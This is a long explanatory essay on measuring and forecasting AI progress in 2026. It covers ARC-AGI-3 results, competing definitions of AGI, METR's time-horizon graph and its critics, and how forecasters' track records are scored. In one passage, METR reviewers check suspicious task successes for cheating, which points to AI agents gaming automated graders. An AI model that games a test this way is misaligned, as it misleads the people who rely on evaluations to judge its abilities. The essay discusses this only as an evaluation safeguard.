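Greg Kamradt, who runs the ARC Prize foundation, endorsed GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page, calling it the best model the foundation had tested and effectively on a par with people on ARC-AGI-3. In the adapted setup, the model had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

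The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, was more impressed than usual. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model a genuine advance but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complains that enthusiasts got an early look at it and sceptics did not. Marcus had an interest in the result because he had campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize had found that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each game. He took the finding as vindication, although he admitted that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

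Other evaluators told Live Science that the record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. This criticism doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the adapted setup changed what the model could remember and did not coach it on the games. Marcus's doubt about open-ended tasks has held up better so far. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which draws on its author's own use of the next version and other people's reactions, reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. An employer would consider that a serious weakness in a person, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for it because its games don't involve a user.

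### Whether the definition decides the verdict

Most of these people agreed about what GPT-6 Astra had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence, which depends on what the term means. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce its arrival. To show this, the paper uses six approaches to the term to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

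| Approach | What it counts | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on cognitive tasks compared with people's | Yes |
| Capability levels | Place on a scale that combines depth and breadth of ability | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities like a well-educated adult's | No |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Economic | Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of evidence |
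| Deflationary | Nothing; it rejects a yes-or-no answer | No verdict |

The demonstration is less striking than it looks. The claim was about performance, so it is unsurprising that it qualified only under the performance approach. Aguilera Briones also chose and sorted the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that others would need to repeat the exercise to validate it. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, before GPT-6 Astra existed.

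That last limitation matters because some verdicts can change while the definitions stay the same. For its verdict under the skill-acquisition approach, the paper relies on the best competition entry of 2025, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A year later that figure was above 91%. This doesn't make the systems AGI under Chollet's definition, which covers any skill that a person can learn, but it removes one of the main reasons for concluding that they aren't.

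ARC Prize's experience supports the view that controlling the definition does not guarantee the verdict. ARC Prize wrote both the definition and the test, and it expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people to learn a new game, but GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many as people.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can "as efficiently as a human can", which leaves open how to measure efficiency. It chose to count actions, but it could have counted money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it, so the model was roughly 19 times as expensive. It also calculated the cost of the electricity that a person's brain would use, at less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that comparison the model cost about half a million times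 as much, although its price covered much more than electricity. Counting actions is the fairest of these measures for a test of learning, but people who chose either of the others would have reported that the model did worse than humans.

ARC Prize can also write another test, and Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Critics could call this moving the goalposts. The foundation's defence is that it said in advance that ARC-AGI-3 would not be the last word, and Chollet has long held that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is fair, but it would be much harder to meet if the new tasks required inventions that most people could not produce either.

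Who defines AGI matters most when a contract depends on the definition. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology that would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI, and at first OpenAI's own board could decide when that had happened. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Neither company could safely leave the decision to the other, because these terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

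The panel seems never to have ruled on anything. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieved. An AGI declaration could therefore no longer end those payments when Brockman spoke about GPT-6 Astra five months later.

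## METR's time-horizon graph

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures models in hours to try to avoid the ceiling that FrontierMath has reached. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In March 2025 METR plotted the horizons of successive models against their release dates and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The graph became the most cited evidence of AI progress, and METR's staff have since put considerable effort into explaining what it does not show.

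METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and became independent in 2023 under Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. Donors fund its work, including a grant of about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though the companies have given it free access and computing credits.

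METR is therefore less dependent on AI companies than Epoch was when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but it still needs their permission to study anything unreleased. When METR worked inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's researchers also have an interest in the result, since many of them worry about catastrophic risks from AI and a steep line draws attention to those risks. But they also publish results that point the other way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, a finding that an organisation trying to exaggerate AI progress would be unlikely to publicise. The New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire",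 as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks, but the steps are the same:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score automatically. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
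2. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure.
3. It gives an AI model the same instructions, along with software that lets it use tools, and usually runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
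4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

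The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Suppose β is 0.69, so that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. Getting from even odds to four to one takes two halvings of the task length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do three-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's fitted curves are mostly flatter than this, so their 80% horizons are even shorter relative to their 50% horizons.

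GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task, and running a model six times on one task reveals much less than running it on six different tasks.

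The doubling time matters more than any single horizon. If a horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every d months, a year later it is

12 × 2^(12/d) hours

That comes to about 39 hours, or one working week, if the doubling time is seven months, and about 121 hours, or three working weeks, if it is 3.6 months.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. In March, after correcting a statistical mistake, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that nobody should take the 12 hours literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and the figures for how long they take humans were more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview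 to the graph, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then stopped adding models.

On 20 November METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this version and warns that measurement is becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

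The working-week figure needs a wide margin of error. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, and 40 hours was already inside the interval for Opus 4.6, which was released seven months before Astra. The claim that models improved a great deal during 2026 doesn't depend on the exact figure.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, but its own researchers, the intended users, found none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models probably struggle with such tasks because companies train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can recognise success in coding or mathematics much more easily than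 in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted forecasts of rapid change, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

These are only a few tests, and METR's staff were both the customers and the judges. Still, the results matter for anyone who expects AI to take over AI research, because deciding what to measure is a large part of that research.

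### What METR says the graph does not show

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, published a note for METR about how people misread the graph. The table combines his points with the answers on METR's page about it.

| What people infer | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for that long | The hours measure how much human work a task involves. Models usually finish several times faster. |
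| It can do anything a person can do in that time | The tasks are mostly software and research. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. |
| Companies can hand over all shorter tasks | Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. |
| An eight-hour horizon replaces an employee's day | The model does what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. Most jobs also involve other people and vaguer goals. |
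| A horizon 20% longer means a better model | The margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. |
| Twice the horizon means twice the automation | A model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways. |

Kwa adds that METR can't measure a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. He also doubts that a three-year horizon has a definite meaning yet, since people do three-year projects with colleagues and none of the tasks in METR's suite involved working with others.

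He stands by the long-run trend he gave in his note, a doubling every six or seven months. On that trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the pace reported in November, they would reach it around mid-2027.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

The harshest critic, the writer Nathan Witkin, concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the graph "cannot be saved", partly because its tasks are so unlike real work. A program grades the tasks, nobody else takes part, and one mistake rarely ruins an attempt. METR had listed these differences itself and scored its tasks for messiness. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

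METR accepts that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It replies that time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although from very different starting points.

Companies have since published evidence about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's graph with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated 80% horizon for the best model of September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

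The comparison exaggerates the gap in two ways. Naam did not have METR's measurements for these models, so he inferred their horizons from scores on a different index. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could finish, and if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's figure of a working week is perhaps ten to twenty times as long.

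A tenfold gap can still mislead anyone who reads the graph as a measure of what AI can do in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees.

### Who the human testers were

Witkin's more original objection is about the testers whose times METR used to measure task length. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original graph used 286 successful attempts at 97 of its longer tasks, about three per task. METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin argues that all but the fastest earned more by going slowly.

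The testers' hourly pay probably matters less than their unfamiliarity with the work. When METR used issues from its own code base, the engineers who maintained that code fixed them 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers did. If METR had timed people who already knew the work, its time horizons could have been much shorter.

METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but it has responded to this criticism elsewhere. A model starts each task without any background, so METR thinks the fair comparison is with a person who also has none. Kwa also argues that errors in the human times hardly affect the trend. If every human time is ten times too long, every horizon is also ten times too long, and the doubling time stays the same.

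Witkin replies that the errors may not be equal across task lengths. An expert can save days on a long task but hardly anything on one that takes a minute. This would lengthen the doubling time, as he says, but by less than his conclusion suggests. Suppose the testers' times are correct for one-minute tasks and the error grows steadily with task length, until the times for 16-hour tasks are ten times too long. On a logarithmic scale, the true horizons would then rise only about two thirds as fast as METR's, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.4. Growth would still be exponential, and the doubling time would still be shorter than METR's original seven months.

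*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty in the times humans took to complete tasks affects METR's results. METR had treated these times as exact and ignored failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

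If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the doubling time itself could be wrong. This bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it. Kwa mentions a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham. The human times for most of the longer tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

Comparing the two public versions of METR's data doesn't settle this. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with its larger suite, most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications.

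Models may also have seen some of the answers in training, because about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions. Companies can train models on similar tasks too, since a computer can grade them. Kwa concedes that it is hard to write automatically graded tasks that don't overstate models' abilities to some degree.

### What a doubling means

Even if METR timed everyone perfectly, a doubling might not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the graph. Nguyen and Fithian examined this in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with log₂ t, where t is the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), and estimated its shape from the data.

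The function was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

METR's observations may help explain the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so differences in their times are a poor measure of the tasks' difficulty.

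Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to some groups of tasks and using it to predict results on others. It beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so this correction barely changes the recent figures.

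They also estimated each model's ability as the α in their equation, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's graph became famous for measuring ability in hours, but it may therefore be better as an index for comparing models' software ability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where a one-degree rise is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Nobody can therefore say whether AI in general is improving exponentially, because the answer depends on the units. This argument seems right about capability in general, but METR's narrower finding still holds, since its horizons did double on the tasks it used. Horizons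 may grow more slowly or quickly on tasks longer than 30 hours, which METR has only begun to investigate.

### How the graph travels

The graph spread because it measures a vague quality, AI capability, in a unit everyone understands. Most benchmark scores mean little to people outside the field, but anyone can picture a week's work. The graph also grew more dramatic with each new model. By February 2026 it could seem that the whole technology world was "hanging on the latest update to one graph", as Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

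The same report said METR had found that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months. METR had found that the length of software tasks models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, was doubling every seven months. The report's wording leaves out the software, the success rate and the human timings, and presents a specific measurement as a general improvement in AI.

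Newsroom America and Faisal also misreported METR's original graph, writing that it showed a doubling about every four months when METR had reported seven. This error makes the trend look steady, although METR's estimate of the pace has nearly doubled. By early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had described the acceleration, putting growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It presented this as a hint that AGI might be only a few years away.

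People with different aims use the graph. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have cited it as a sign that AGI is close, safety advocates have cited it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy in case AI replaces whole departments. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it has also persuaded investors. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared it with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to climate change. Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders have cited it to argue for a slowdown. The writer Benjamin Todd used it to suggest that AI might soon take on projects lasting several weeks, and forecasters have based timelines on it.

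The missing caveats matter more to some of these readers than to others. An investor who hopes to replace employees needs to know about reliability and messy work, which the 50% line does not show. Someone worried about cyberattacks can reasonably care about a 50% success rate, or even a much lower one, because an attacker can often try again. The graph does not show either of them how much AI speeds up a company's research, since that also depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking results.

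This resembles what sociologists call the certainty trough. METR's staff know how they estimated the time horizons and are among the most cautious people discussing them. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has complained of people "reading too much into the graph", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson repeated. METR has also recommended an MIT Technology Review article that called the graph the most misunderstood in AI.

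METR shares some of the blame, though. When it announced the original study, it cautioned that models could not reliably do even fairly simple remote office work and that the link to real-world impact was unclear. But its summary referred to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without mentioning the 50% success rate, and mentioned software only in its forecast. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus blamed social media for generalizing from software to tasks in general, and acknowledged that the paper itself had not done so. Witkin blames METR's own publicity, and he has a point about the wording, since METR's short phrase was bound to spread further than its caution.

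## Forecasters and their track record

People who turn METR's graph into predictions about AI often have no special knowledge of how models work. They ask to be trusted because they have put probabilities on events before, and anyone can compare those probabilities with what happened. The best known are the superforecasters, a name the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave to the most accurate participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored in the early 2010s. Their record shows that they are skilled forecasters, but they would need a record on AI questions to show that the skill carries over to AI.

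### Scoring two forecasters

A track record means little if forecasters can improve it by exaggerating. Tournaments therefore use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. A common one is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

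Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, of which seven happen. The bold one gave every event 90% and the cautious one gave every event 70%. Their average scores are

- bold: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25
- cautious: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21

The bold forecaster leaned the right way seven times out of ten and still did no better than someone who answered 50% throughout. The rule is proper because a person who believes p but reports q can expect a score of

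p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A company that exaggerates in a press release faces no comparable penalty.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped other people forecast more accurately.

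By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
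| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row were a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both far worse than always answering 50%. But these four questions are not a fair sample, because all of them had surprising outcomes. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate.

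The climate technology forecasts help explain why. The experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. They had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters had in both AI and climate technology, but it came only in AI.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. Even so, this evidence suggests that a forecast of next year's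 benchmark score should probably start by extending the current trend.

### The newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026 it asked about METR's 80% time horizon, when the longest was 1.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

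The superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. They expected models to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. They had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 more than the experts had. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

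The forecasts people care about most, such as those about AGI, cannot be scored until someone decides whether the event has happened. LEAP's panellists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Questions about other people's future opinions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found a mistake in how the report had framed one such question.

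The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced the institute's finding that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that an earlier LEAP post on when AI would overtake superforecasters made them sound "bullish" and left out the full report's nuances. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in how AI compares with superforecasters, and the institute has an interest in its own benchmark.

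### Ajeya Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few hours because recent progress looked faster.

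Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours.

In November METR used its new tasks to put the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is roughly the top of her January range, and it is closer in doublings to the 24-hour forecast she retracted (0.7 doublings away) than to the 100-hour forecast that replaced it (1.3 doublings away). She may well have overcorrected, though METR's figure is too rough to settle which forecast was better, and newer models may score higher.

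Her list of things AI would probably still be unable to do has fared worse. It included writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Todd (2026) observed in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most famous AI forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed story about how AI might automate programming and then AI research, reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Part of the team's authority came from earlier forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said that Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the coming years later read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". It also introduced Eli Lifland as the top-ranked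 forecaster in a RAND programme. Lifland's ranking is stronger evidence than a single good blog post because it is a scored record, while people remember the posts that came true.

The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it. Many readers took 2027 as the date the team expected. The team has since revised its forecasts several times. The "automated coder" in the table is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming.

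| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027; Lifland's median for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder is 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers, probably in 2027 (the whole team) |

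AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's graph and the impressive performance of Opus 4.6.

The team also publicly grades its own predictions, which few of its critics do. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. It also acknowledged that China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario, and that a survey showed no rise in public concern.

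The same update made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments or companies slow AI down, as the team is campaigning for them to do, nobody will learn whether the dates were right.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its forecast dates forward sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

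### Repeated underestimates

A well-calibrated forecaster's predictions should be too high about as often as they are too low. Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had guessed too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but by September the best model had scored 94%. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Todd says AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

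Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but nobody has scored his other forecasts, and one correct prediction doesn't establish a track record.

These misses are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so many forecasts were wrong for the same reason. Some other forecasts were close or too high. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey in which Cotra came third had median forecasts for 2025 of 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 80.9%.

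The record discredits the idea that success at forecasting geopolitics makes someone a reliable guide to the speed of AI, but it doesn't show that people whose forecasts haven't been scored are better. Todd has a useful rule of thumb that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18. He could work it out only because the leaders had committed to dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* likewise gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance, while crediting the company for making one.

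Forecasters who always underestimate AI progress have trouble judging significance, because every new model looks like a breakthrough to them.

### What benchmark accuracy can't settle

Forecasting surveys rely heavily on benchmarks because their scores are public and arrive on time. In the 2025 survey, half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. They scored about the same as those who expected this later, so there is no sign in these results that relying on benchmarks favours people who already believe benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

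Epoch AI's explanation is that people with different timelines may expect similar scores. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about what the scores mean. Adding more benchmark questions to the survey would not show which of them is right about that.

Questions about the world outside the benchmarks are more informative, though the results are mixed. The 2025 respondents expected leading AI companies to have revenue of $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that AI 2027's 65% figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's speed-up of software research was at only 17% of the predicted level.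 The team reported in November that this same measure was five months ahead. Either AI's usefulness to researchers rose extremely fast in 2026 or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

Short-range accuracy may also be a poor guide to accuracy on the long-range claims that matter most. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This is limited evidence, because the participants were all fairly close in accuracy and 38 questions can't separate them well. Still, nobody can yet cite the tournament to show that better forecasters share their view of extinction risk. More questions will resolve in 2030.

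AI 2027 partly gets round this by predicting a detailed path to a distant event, because the early steps can prove wrong long before the event is due. Events so far have followed that path closely enough to count in its favour, but they can't test the last part, in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Surprise as a measure of significance

When people call an AI result significant, they often mean that it should change what others expect. To check this, someone must have recorded an expectation before the result, since people who have seen it tend to remember having half expected it. If a forecaster gave an event probability p, a standard measure of the surprise when it happens is

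−log₂ p

which counts how many coin tosses in a row would have to come up heads to be equally unlikely. Olympiad gold was worth about 5.4 tosses to the superforecasters and 3.5 to the experts.

Whether an advance is surprising depends on which forecasters one asks. Most respondents to the 2025 survey would have found a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of that year unremarkable, perhaps because they started from OpenAI's inflated score for o3. Todd, who joined LEAP that August, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP forecasts. For that group, 40% at the end of 2025 would have been a year early.

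A surprising result also doesn't always teach much. Imagine two forecasters who each gave olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.8% chance and AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. The first thought gold had a 10% chance if AGI was coming by 2035 and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The second thought it had a 2.8% chance either way. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if AGI is coming ÷ chance if it isn't)

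so the first forecaster's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%, while the second's don't move. Both were equally surprised. To learn in advance whether a result should matter to them, one would have to ask each for the conditional forecasts as well, and surveys seldom do.

Cotra's retraction shows that surprise can have a limited effect. Her expected time horizon more than quadrupled, but she kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, after briefly wondering whether it was too high. She thought such research also needed judgement and creativity, which METR's software tasks hardly measure.

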